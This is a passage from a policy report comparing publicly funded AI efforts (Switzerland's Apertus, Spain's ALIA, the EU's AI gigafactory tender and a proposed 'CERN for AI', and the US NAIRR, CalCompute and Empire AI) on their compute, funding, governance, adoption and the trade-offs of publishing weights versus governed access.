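That infrastructure limits how much training the team can do. If all 10,752 processors worked on one model for a year, they would supply 94 million GPU hours, between 10 and 16 times what the first 70B model needed, depending on whether one counts the overheads. Training compute for leading models grows by that much in less than two years, at the 4.1-fold annual rate that Korinek and Vipra report. More efficient methods would let the team do more with the same machine, but companies can use them too. In practice, the team can't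 have the whole machine. Apertus already takes a significant share of Switzerland's public AI compute, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who manages its user community, acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about the allocation.

Neither project claims to be building a frontier model. At the release of version 1.5, Schlag said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026). María González Veracruz, Spain's secretary of state for AI, made the same point about ALIA in Información's *María González Veracruz, secretaria de estado de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). She wanted a model that handles Spanish and the country's co-official languages well, because commercial models miss much of the culture behind them. That is a reasonable use of €10 million, but it means neither model passes the test of scale.

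### Who uses them

People had downloaded Apertus 1.8 million times by the end of 2025 and more than 4 million times by the first anniversary of its launch. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million downloads in a single month. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one organisation can download a model many times, or download it and never run it. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 outside deployments of Apertus and more than 100 models derived from it.

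The best-documented deployment is in the canton of Ticino, which uses Apertus to translate administrative documents. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how Artificialy adapted the smaller model for the canton. The migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages and doesn't want to send them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus on its own hardware to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for changes in politicians' positions.

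Liip, a Zurich software agency, was less impressed when it tested Apertus in a search tool that answers questions about the city. Version 1.5 followed instructions better and declined to answer more often when it lacked information, but it still made too many statements that the sources didn't support. Liip hasn't used Apertus for any client.

ALIA's figures are far worse. One version of the 40-billion-parameter assistant had only 174 downloads in a month. El Español's figure of €58,620 per download means little, because it divides the model's whole budget by one month's downloads of one version. The newspaper blames the low number on the model's size, since most small firms can't afford the hardware to run it. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) also lists versions with 2 and 7 billion parameters from the same centre.

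López replied at a trade fair in March 2026 by presenting companies that were building on ALIA, mostly to simplify dealings with public offices. When reporters asked whether any of these products were in use, he said only that they were at different stages, according to El Español's *Óscar López defiende ALIA ante el fracaso de descargas* (2026). By June, González Veracruz could name some that were in use. The company 1MillionBot was using ALIA in assistants for the city councils of Avilés and Murcia and for the Catalan government. One such assistant can serve thousands of residents from a single download, so ALIA may have more users than downloads, but nobody has published how many.

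### What a published model still needs

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that if open source is to win, "it must go public". They note that a programmer with an ordinary computer can find a fault in an open-source program, fix it and share the repair, but can't retrain a large AI model. Someone has to pay to host the model, adapt it to particular tasks and keep it up to date.

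Feedback is harder to supply, because an open model's conversations are held by whichever company hosts it. More than ten providers now offer Apertus, which protects users if one withdraws but scatters the records that the developers would need to improve the model. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton began offering Apertus in its assistant, Lumo, where users who opt in can share anonymised chats with the research team. People who choose a privacy-minded service may be reluctant to share their chats.

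The software around the model also matters. Liip's tool gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population partly because the search system failed to select the latest source, a problem that improving Apertus would not have fixed.

Tan and colleagues answer the objection that commercial hosts already do this work by arguing that companies can change their policies. They point to Alibaba, which ended free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026, and Meta, which has reportedly turned towards closed models. They want public bodies to fund hosting and later training as well as the first training run. Tan has a stake in this because he leads a public hosting service and works for Current AI, and both would benefit.

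The history of Apertus only partly supports them. Hosting was the easier problem, and companies such as Swisscom, Amazon and Microsoft supplied much of it within months. The main obstacle for Apertus is its performance. A public hosting budget would help people reach a weak model but give them no reason to prefer it, so the same money might do more if spent on later training or collecting feedback.

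Tan's service is the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that lets anyone use Apertus and other public models for free. It reserved 115,000 GPU hours for September 2025, the month Apertus came out, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). That is enough to run about 160 processors day and night. The donors included Amazon Web Services, the hosting companies Exoscale and Cudo Compute, and public bodies in Switzerland, Singapore and Australia. The team's grants came from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation, according to Public AI's *International Access to Swiss AI's Apertus Language Model Now Available* (2025). None of the named donors controls the service alone, though Amazon Web Services is among the largest cloud companies in the world. None has to renew its gift either, so a hospital could not safely build on such a service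 without a longer commitment.

In July 2026 CSCS opened its own hosting service to Swiss academics. Fewer people can use it, but it is more stable because CSCS both owns the machine and runs the model.

Current AI, a partnership founded at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, has begun a 12-month effort to build a complete, easy-to-use AI service entirely from open-source components. Its first prototype, Alpha Chat, took seven weeks and runs on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. Alpha Chat shows which tools it is using, and users can delete all their data with one click. Current AI says it is mobilising $2.5 billion over five years, but this is a fundraising goal and doesn't show how much the organisation can already spend. The full sum would pay for a great deal of hosting and adaptation, but it is small compared with the hundreds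 of billions that the largest companies invest every year.

### Publishing weights or governing access

Publishing a model's weights disperses power because nobody can take them back, and that also makes misuse hard to stop. If a published model turns out to give dangerous help, its developers can release a safer version, but existing copies will still work. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its refusals.

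Before the first release, the Apertus team tested by hand whether the model would help with weapons, medical disinformation and influence campaigns, among other harms. The team found room for improvement but no reason to delay the release. On HarmBench, where a lower score means fewer harmful answers, Apertus 70B scored 31.9, compared with 10.6 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and 38.8 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These results are tolerable mainly because Apertus isn't very capable, and criminals could already get better help from other published models.

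This defence weakens as a public model approaches the frontier. In 2026 some developers withheld frontier models because of their cyber capabilities. A public laboratory with an equally capable model would have to choose between publishing a tool that attackers could use and keeping it under central control, as companies do.

A commons doesn't have to publish everything. Te Hiku Media restricts the use of its Māori recordings, and a public laboratory could similarly keep a model's weights on its own machines and offer the model as a service. Everyone might have access to its ordinary functions, while hospitals, banks and electricity companies that passed a check could also use it to look for flaws in their own systems. The operator could suspend a user who attacked someone else's system, and an independent panel could hear the appeal. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States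 already lets researchers experiment remotely on the internals of open-weight models, and a laboratory might adapt the method so that outside researchers could study a model whose weights it keeps private.

Under governed access, however, users could no longer run their own copy of the model. Ticino and Bajour chose Apertus partly because they could keep it in-house. They would instead have to send their documents to the operator, and as Schlag warns, "whoever serves the model sees every query you send it". The operator, or a government that controls it, could also cut people off. Schlag argues that Switzerland needs its own AI because access to foreign models isn't guaranteed, and Blick gives the example of Anthropic blocking Claude in June 2026 because of US export controls. Citizens of a country without its own model would have the same worry about a Swiss service. Elected representatives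 on the operator's board and a legal right to appeal would reduce the danger, but they would protect users less than a copy of the weights would.

Governed access also prevents little misuse if someone else publishes an equally capable model. A public laboratory could therefore restrict access to a dangerous model until comparable weights were available elsewhere, and then release its own. This would add little risk, but the public would never get unrestricted access to a dangerous capability until a company or another state had released it. Someone would also have to decide which capabilities were dangerous enough to withhold, who could use them in the meantime, and when to release them. For Apertus, these decisions would currently fall to the scientists who run the project and their funders.

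## Europe's promised "CERN for AI" and the gigafactories

Apertus and ALIA each depended on one country's supercomputer, and neither came close to matching frontier models. European governments faced a similar limit in particle physics after the Second World War, when none could rival the United States or the Soviet Union alone. In 1954 twelve of them pooled their money to found CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research. European politicians have promised a "CERN for AI" since 2024, but the EU's main offer so far is contracts under which public bodies would rent computing time from data centres that private consortia build and run.

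### How CERN works

A treaty binds CERN's member states. They contribute in proportion to national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget, but each state has one vote on the council that governs the laboratory. The treaty also rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

If an AI laboratory with a budget of €10 billion a year adopted these rules, a country with a fifth of the members' total income would pay €2 billion and a country with a hundredth would pay €100 million, but they would have equal votes. No large contributor could run the laboratory alone, though its parliament might well object to paying 20 times as much for the same vote.

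Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI research laboratories, name six attributes they think made CERN succeed. An international treaty gives it legitimacy and financial stability. CERN takes only public money and is independent of industry, of any single country and of the European Commission. Each member appoints both a scientific and a political delegate to its governing body. Its funding is large and lasts for decades, because the treaty commits the members. It concentrates people and equipment in one place. Scientists from all over Europe work there for a time and take what they learn back to their home institutions.

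Most of these attributes would help a public AI laboratory, but it would benefit less than CERN does from stable funding. A particle collider stays useful for decades, whereas AI chips need replacing within years and the cost of a frontier model has been doubling or tripling every year. If a treaty guaranteed the same budget every year, an AI laboratory would stay open but fall behind the frontier.

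### Proposals for an AI counterpart

*CERN for AI* (2024), written by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations (then called the International Center for Future Generations), estimated that its proposed AI laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. That is at least €10 billion a year, while CERN's annual spending is a little over one billion Swiss francs. Most of the paper's argument concerns computing power. Europe's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips at the time, mostly older models, and Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. The laboratory would have one main site for researchers and one to five sites for chips, and would pursue several approaches to making AI trustworthy.

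*Building CERN for AI*, published by the International Center for Future Generations in early 2025, describes how such a laboratory might be run. A board of member countries would have final control. Two independent expert boards would advise it, one on whether the work still served the laboratory's mission and the other on when to scale up and release systems. Programme directors would fund outside teams, and in-house teams would do the work that needed tight security. The first members would be EU countries, neighbouring countries and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom and Canada.

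This plan departs from CERN in several ways. Companies would contribute money, and the laboratory would earn more by licensing technology and renting out compute. It would keep some results secret for security. The EU would create the laboratory by regulation, as a joint undertaking (a partnership with its own staff and budget) under Article 187 of the EU's founding treaty. That is much quicker than asking every national parliament to ratify a new treaty, but it does less to commit governments for decades.

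CAIRNE and the Centre disagree most about the role of companies. Hoos and Irgens see purely public funding as the protection against private interests, while the Centre wants companies involved from the start because European research often fails to reach the market. Under either plan, a single institution would employ researchers and decide what they work on.

### From a laboratory to a purchasing contract

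Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea in 2024, when she promised a European AI Research Council that would "pool all of our resources" as CERN does. In February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, she announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories. The Commission called the gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens call this "playing with words", and they are right in substance. A gigafactory is a very large data centre that sells computing services, so it has no research programme for member countries to direct. Private companies would also pay most of the cost, so InvestAI dropped the exclusively public funding as well as the shared research programme.

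It also gave up the single location, since InvestAI included four sites. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had expected four or five applicants but received 77 proposals for 60 locations, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The plan has since grown to as many as seven sites in at least seven countries. More governments now have a reason to contribute, but each site gets a smaller share of the money.

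In January 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/150, which put the gigafactories under the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the partnership that already runs Europe's shared supercomputers. EuroHPC has the same Article 187 basis that the Centre had recommended, so its legal form would have allowed it to run a laboratory. But the EU did not give the gigafactories a treaty like the one that makes CERN's funding last. Their money has to come from the EU's seven-year budgets and from national budgets, both of which governments can cut.

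The regulation allowed two kinds of support, as the European digital policy group Open Future explains in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). Public bodies could pay part of the cost of the computing equipment, or they could promise to buy an equivalent amount of computing time. The call for tenders of 30 July 2026 used the second option. Direct investment wouldn't have guaranteed any public control, but it would have given governments a much stronger claim to part-ownership of the machines than they have as customers.

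According to e15's Czech report *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*, the planned public money had meanwhile shrunk from €20 billion to €10 billion, and the call was more than half a year behind schedule. The Commission expects another €20 billion from private investors. The €30 billion total resembles what the Centre asked for, but two-thirds of it is private money and up to seven separate sites would share it.

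### What the contract buys

Agence Europe lists 18 member states that have agreed to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC JU. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), consortia of companies, investors and public bodies bid to build and run a gigafactory site. EuroHPC JU's governing board then chooses the winners with help from independent experts and a financial institution. EuroHPC JU says member states have no role in the evaluation, but a consortium can't win without a government's support, because the EU contributes only where participating states pay at least as much.

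The winning consortium raises the money, buys the chips and opens the site within 18 months of signing. After a technical audit, public bodies start paying for their computing time in instalments over five years, at a price agreed in advance. The computing time comes with software for developing models and with ready-made AI services, so a small public office without AI engineers can use it. If the EU finds money for a second phase, the consortium has 12 months to expand the site and cannot raise its price for a given amount of computing performance.

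EuroHPC JU wants four medium and three large sites. It counts chips by how many of Nvidia's H100 processors would give the same performance.

| Per site | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU money, at most | €400 million | €800 million |
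| Equipment cost needed to receive all the EU money | €2.9 billion | €5.9 billion |

The current EU budget covers the first phase, a total of €1 billion of EU money across all seven sites. The other €4 billion depends on the budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not yet agreed on.

The last row of the table follows from a rule that the EU may pay no more than 17% of the consortium's spending on computing equipment in each phase. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. Suppose a large site costs €5 billion, including €4 billion for computing equipment. The EU could then pay at most €680 million, well short of the advertised €1 billion. If national governments paid the same amount, public bodies would contribute €1.36 billion, which is 34% of the equipment cost but only 27% of the site cost. The consortium would also have to pay for electricity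 and staff from customer revenue.

### One large site in figures

Portugal hopes to host a large site at Sines, on its Atlantic coast. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that Portugal has up to €200 million of public money for computing time there, and that EuroHPC JU would match it. The first phase would then have up to €400 million, or €80 million a year for five years.

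How much computing time this buys depends on unpublished prices, so the following costs are invented. Say the site opens with 40,000 chips and the equipment costs €1.2 billion. The EU's limit is then €204 million, just enough for its full contribution. Including the building, electricity, staff and a return for investors, the operator needs €2.4 billion in revenue over five years. If the machine is always busy and everyone pays the same price, public bodies provide a sixth of the revenue and get a sixth of the time. That is equivalent to about 6,700 chips running continuously, compared with the 10,752 processors in Switzerland's Alps supercomputer. A volume discount, which EuroHPC JU asks bidders to offer, would buy somewhat more time.

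If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 6,700 chips can do about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is three times what training Apertus 70B took and a little over half of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The whole machine could do 1.2 × 10²⁶ in the same time. Public bodies would have enough hours for such a run, which would use less than a third of those they had bought. However, the contract obliges the operator only to make its best efforts to provide a large block of chips at once, by mutual agreement with the public bodies. This clause could make a sixfold difference to the amount of computing that public bodies can use to train a model.

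Neither figure meets the test of scale. A site whose contract is signed in early 2027 would probably open in the second half of 2028. If frontier training compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the leading runs by then would use about 280 times as much as those in mid-2024. Even 100,000 chips working together for 90 days would provide only about eight times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

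The operator in this example also has to find €2 billion from other customers. If they bought only half of what the operator expected, it would be €1 billion short, and public bodies would not be obliged to make up the difference.

### Who would steer a gigafactory

Some of those other customers may be American cloud companies. EuroHPC JU allows hyperscalers (very large cloud providers) to serve as anchor customers, which rent a lot of capacity for a long time. They may run their part of the site themselves, and the services they sell from it need not meet the EU's sovereignty conditions. Operators have good reason to want them. Open Future points out that data-centre owners already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts recover the investment faster. If gigafactory operators do the same, Europe would be relying on the companies whose dominance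 the gigafactories are supposed to reduce.

KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, asked EuroHPC JU in March to exclude any consortium in which non-European cloud companies hold a dominant position. The tender partly meets this request. A company or public body under European control must lead each consortium, and Europeans must operate the core of the site under EU law. The site should also run on European software within four years of opening, but European chips are optional. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the consortia, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, so much of the equipment money will probably go to American companies.

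A public governance body will oversee each site and monitor who uses it, including the customers of any American cloud company there. It must approve any substantial change in ownership or purpose, as well as access agreements with foreign organisations that raise security concerns. These powers would make a hostile takeover difficult, but they don't include deciding which models get trained, and they offer little protection against dependence on a large customer. In the Sines example, a cloud company that rented half the machine would bring in €1.2 billion, three times as much as the public bodies would, so the operator would be reluctant to offend it.

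The July call also dropped CERN's rule on open results. EuroHPC JU says users need certainty that their data and proprietary models will stay under their exclusive control. Computing services normally promise this, but it means a company can train a model at a publicly supported site and publish nothing. Public bodies still decide how to use their own sixth and could train an open model with it.

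The EU has supported model training separately through the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition for computing time that a project called EUROPA won in June 2026. Such a prize can help one team train one model, but it neither creates a council where member countries could choose the next project nor obliges anyone to fund one.

### The bids so far

Bidding was supposed to close on 12 November 2026, but by the end of that month neither the competition for large sites nor the one for medium sites had closed. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers. The lack of offers is weak evidence about demand, since bidders often wait until the last days. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory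 Consortia* (2026) postponed the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit money. It also required anyone who had already bid to resubmit. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reported that the deadline for large sites was then extended to 30 December because bidders needed more time.

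Several consortia have nevertheless said they intend to bid. The Spanish one includes the national and Catalan governments, Telefónica, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS and the AI company Multiverse Computing. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a Nordic and Baltic group that would spread its chips over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. It also describes AION, a consortium that includes the French telecoms companies Orange and Iliad. Deutsche Telekom was still considering a bid but had doubts about the economics.

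Partly state-owned companies dominate Italy's planned bid. TIM would lead it and Poste Italiane, now TIM's majority shareholder, would coordinate. The energy company Eni and the defence company Leonardo would also take part. Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato* raises the question of whether the site would serve Italian industry as a whole or mainly benefit a few large operators. The risk of capture here comes from national champions as well as American companies. A government that owns part of the bidder has a strong incentive to promise it public money, and a rival Italian consortium could not win without such a promise. Keeping governments out of the evaluation does not remove this conflict of interest.

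Three unnamed participants in the bidding told the outlet Reporter that the industry's early enthusiasm for the business model was giving way to scepticism, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. They may be bargaining for better terms, but Deutsche Telekom's hesitation suggests that the doubts are real. Industry experts told Reporter that the main concern was demand, because very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The experts also said that the sites must divide their computing evenly between training and running models, while actual demand is closer to 30% for training and 70% for running. This second objection seems weaker, because the even split in the tender applies to the time that public bodies buy at medium sites, and divides that time between development platforms and ready-made services.

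Public money may also go to sites that would exist without it. The Czech company České Radiokomunikace is already building a data centre near Prague, and e15 reports that it will open even if the company's gigafactory bid fails. If the bid succeeds, public bodies will still get computing time, but the contract may add less capacity than the official figures imply.

### What private finance adds

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) presents the public sector as an anchor customer that makes a very large investment less risky. Guaranteed public purchases would help attract more than €20 billion of private money, and the sites would open within 18 months of selection. The strongest part of this case is that public bodies pay nothing until a site works, so investors lose money first if construction costs double or the chips become obsolete early.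 No European government has offered to put up €30 billion for AI by itself.

Progress has been slower than planned. Selection was at one point due by the end of 2025, and Virkkunen now hopes that projects can start within a year. Governments share the blame with companies, since she and EuroHPC JU both say that governments asked for more time to arrange their funding. A wholly public laboratory would have faced the same budget procedures and needed far more money from governments.

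Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, thinks the scheme looks more like a subsidy for private enterprise than a traditional public computing programme. Whether it is a subsidy depends on the price public bodies pay. If they pay what other large customers pay, they are buying a service, and the operator mainly gains certainty.

Even at a fair price, the €20 billion of private money mostly pays for computing that private customers will use. In the Sines example, the site costs €60,000 per chip over five years. If governments spent their €400 million on their own machine at the same cost, they would get about the same 6,700 chips, or slightly more because they would pay no profit. They could set the schedule and keep using the chips after the fifth year. But they would bear every delay and cost overrun, and could never borrow the other 33,000 chips for a large training run.

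Private finance lowers the risk for public bodies and gives them a chance of occasional access to a much bigger machine. European start-ups may gain more, if they can rent capacity that would otherwise be in another country or not exist. In return, governments give up ownership and most of their say over how the site develops. When the five years of payments end, they will have to negotiate again for computing time. In the Sines example, they would do so as customers who had provided a sixth of the operator's revenue.

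## The National AI Research Resource and CalCompute: public computing in the United States

The main American scheme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), gives researchers and teachers time on machines they could not otherwise afford. It combines publicly funded supercomputers with computing that companies donate, whereas European public bodies would buy computing time from private operators under the gigafactory contracts. California passed a law in 2025 to plan its own public computing cluster, CalCompute, and New York has already built one.

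### The task force's design

In 2020 Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, to set up a task force on shared computing for AI. Its 12 members came in equal numbers from universities, government and private organisations. The NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), proposed a federation of at least 18 providers instead of one national machine. Researchers and students would reach these through a single website, which would also offer data, software and training. Except for those at small firms with federal research grants, company researchers would have only limited access, for work in the public interest.

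A steering committee of senior officials from federal agencies would set the strategy and choose the providers, while an independent organisation would handle daily operations. That organisation would also pick the six to eight members of a user committee, which could request new machines and raise complaints but not decide anything. By Ostrom's standards, this arrangement is weak on collective choice. Garrido-Merchán found the same weakness in public computing pools generally.

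Federal agencies could include computing credits in their research grants, and anyone else eligible could apply to the operating organisation for computing time. Its staff would decide within two weeks on small requests, worth about $1,000, or enough for one class for a semester. Expert panels would meet every quarter to judge larger requests. The director could give out 5–10% of the total computing time in emergencies.

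The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources. It expected machines to last six years and planned to invest another $750 million every two years to keep them up to date. It based the estimate on what researchers typically used, about $53 million of computing investment per 1,000 users, so it budgeted for thousands of ordinary projects. But it also wanted at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters.

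### The pilot

NSF started a NAIRR pilot in January 2024 with voluntary contributions from other agencies and companies. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* lists several supercomputers that NSF already supported, including Delta, Frontera and Bridges-2. According to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*, the companies that contributed included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Intel and IBM. Researchers could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and datasets from NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. NSF's director said that the first round had room for only 35 of the 50 projects that had passed review.

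NSF reports that the pilot went on to support more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students, with help from 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners. By September 2026 NSF counted more than 800 projects. It was also setting up an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, to run the website, coordinate the providers and train users. According to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a post on Granted AI's commercial blog, the award for the centre is $35 million and NAIRR now allocates computing time every month.

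### A permanent programme without a law

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and Government Executive (2026) describes NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. But no law requires NSF to keep it. The pilot began under an executive order from President Biden, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. NSF continued the pilot after President Trump revoked the order.

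The CREATE AI Act would give NAIRR a legal basis. Four senators, two from each party, reintroduced it in 2026. According to Congress Docket, a bill-summary site, it would require NSF to set up NAIRR within a year and would let federal agencies, states and private organisations contribute. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the House version as passed by the full committee. An earlier version passed a Senate committee but never became law.

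The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would also establish NAIRR, but as part of a larger package, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft would override some state AI laws, which makes it much more controversial than a computing programme. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by 17 September, though one sponsor hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

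Even if one of these bills passes, NAIRR will need money every year. Congress usually authorises a programme in one law and funds it through a separate appropriation. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, the House committee proposed $25 million for NAIRR (Council of Graduate Schools, *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025) and the Senate committee proposed $30 million (Council of Graduate Schools, *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025). The final law provided $30 million, according to a summary by the University of Colorado.

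That is 7% of the $440 million the task force had planned for a typical year, and half of what it had set aside just for running the website, training users and similar work. The true gap is smaller, because NSF and other agencies pay for their supercomputers from other budgets and the companies' contributions are free.

The money also depends on Congress rejecting the president's budgets. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, more than twice what the president had requested. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) requests $3.96 billion in discretionary funding, less than half of the 2026 amount. It still includes $655 million for AI, but NAIRR would have to compete for its share inside a much smaller agency.

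### California's unfunded plan and New York's machine

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks. It also creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, which should preferably be part of the University of California. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, CalCompute must include a fully owned and hosted platform and the staff to run it.

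The consortium has 14 members. The state's secretary of government operations appoints eight: four from universities and national laboratories, and four technology experts. The speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and a Senate committee appoints three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. This gives workers and the public more of a voice than NAIRR's design does, but one official in the governor's administration appoints the majority.

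By 1 January 2027, the consortium must report on the computing that California already has, the cost of building CalCompute and possible funding sources. The report must also recommend how to govern the cluster and choose its users, and describe any proposed deals with technology companies. The consortium then dissolves, so its members would not govern the cluster they had designed.

None of this takes effect until the legislature appropriates money for it. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, said that the legislature had not yet done so. The state therefore could not form the consortium that was supposed to report on what CalCompute would cost. An outside group has asked for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund to write the report itself. The group might produce useful research, but it would not have the members and appointments that the law requires.

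New York is much further along with Empire AI, a consortium of public and private universities with a computing centre at the University at Buffalo. Its first machine, Alpha, started in 2024. According to the university's news site, UBNow (2026), the second, Beta, cost $40 million and came online in August 2026. *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (HR&Advisors, 2025) describes a third phase, planned for completion by 2027.

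Empire AI has more than $500 million in public and private backing, including up to $340 million of state capital funding, according to the Central New York Business Journal. Member universities also pay. In February 2025 the governor proposed another $90 million of state capital, with new members to add $50 million and the state university system $25 million over ten years (Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* (2025)). Empire AI was probably easier to fund than CalCompute because the governor made it her project and the universities would get computing time for their money.

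| | Requested | Authorised or appropriated | Spent or awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $2.6 billion over six years (January 2023) | CREATE AI Act not passed (September 2026); $30 million appropriated for fiscal year 2026 | $35 million reported for the operations centre (2026) |
| CalCompute | No amount yet; cost estimate due January 2027 | Law signed September 2025; no appropriation by May 2026 | Nothing, because the law needs an appropriation to take effect |
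| Empire AI | $90 million of additional state capital (February 2025) | Up to $340 million of state capital in total (by August 2026) | $40 million for Beta (August 2026) |

### What the machines could train

Beta has 288 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Empire AI. If each does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (two and a half times the rate assumed for the gigafactory chips), the machine could do 2.2 × 10²⁴ in 90 days, about as many as it took to train Spain's ALIA. Training Apertus 70B on it would take about nine months, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model more than four years.

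No single team will get the whole machine. SUNY, the state university system, says more than 300 projects are waiting to use it. If 300 projects shared it equally, each would get the equivalent of one chip for almost a year. That is enough to train a model with a billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, or to adapt and test a much larger open-weight model.

NAIRR has more capacity, but it is spread over many sites. Granted AI gives the total as 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If this is the peak rate for AI calculations and training achieves 40% of it, the machines together could do 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, almost twice what training Apertus 70B took. Training a trillion-parameter model on as much text as Apertus would take them nearly two years, although a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token would need much less computation. Machines in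 different states are also hard to combine for one training run, and hundreds of other projects need them.

A larger budget would help NAIRR only temporarily. Assuming, for illustration, that an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2, NAIRR's $30 million would buy 15 million hours, enough to train about three models like Apertus 70B. The $375 million a year that the task force wanted for resources would buy about seven times the computing used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. If the computing used to train leading models keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, it will grow sevenfold in about 17 months. To train a model on that scale, NSF would also have to spend the whole year's money on it and turn away all other users.

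### Access and accountability

None of these schemes meets the test of scale, but researchers don't need as much computing power as the companies to check the companies' products. A team that tests a model for bias or security flaws has to run it many times, which takes far less computing than training it. The task force named auditing, testing and AI safety among the fields that wider access would help.

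There is good evidence that NAIRR has widened access. It has supported projects in all 50 states, and in 2024 reviewers received more good applications than the program could support, which suggests demand for the computing was real. Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation* describes it as an active platform for research and teaching.

It is much less clear whether this makes companies more accountable. A count of projects doesn't show how many tested a company's model, or whether any company changed its behaviour as a result. The students may also end up working for the companies they were supposed to check, as most new AI PhDs already do. The task force even suggested that recruitment pipelines could attract partners. It also budgeted $5 million a year for an independent evaluator to compare results with what would have happened without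 NAIRR. That comparison would be far more informative than the totals NSF publishes, especially if it followed former students into their jobs.

Public money can also help researchers build alternatives. NSF is paying $75 million towards a project in which the Allen Institute for AI will develop fully open models for science, which outsiders can inspect. Nvidia is contributing $77 million, slightly more than the government.

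### Dependence on donors

The task force wrote that the federal government must be NAIRR's main funder, because a resource that relied on user fees would not widen access. It still allowed companies to contribute computing, data or models in return for access to NAIRR's resources. NSF has little choice but to accept such help, because it has only $30 million a year for NAIRR.

A gift can be valuable to researchers without costing the donor much. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had promised the pilot one million hours on H100 chips. At the same invented price of $2 an hour, those hours are worth $2 million, and they could supply about two-thirds of the computing that ALIA took. But researchers who build their software and habits around one company's cloud may have to pay that company when the free hours run out. A donor can also decline to renew its gift, and NSF could replace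 only some of the lost computing.

Access to models creates a more direct conflict of interest. A researcher who studies a closed model with free credits from its developer needs that developer's continued consent. The developer also runs the model, so it can see the researcher's tests. There is no public evidence that a donor has used this position to discourage criticism of its products, but a researcher who expects to need more credits may still hold back criticism.

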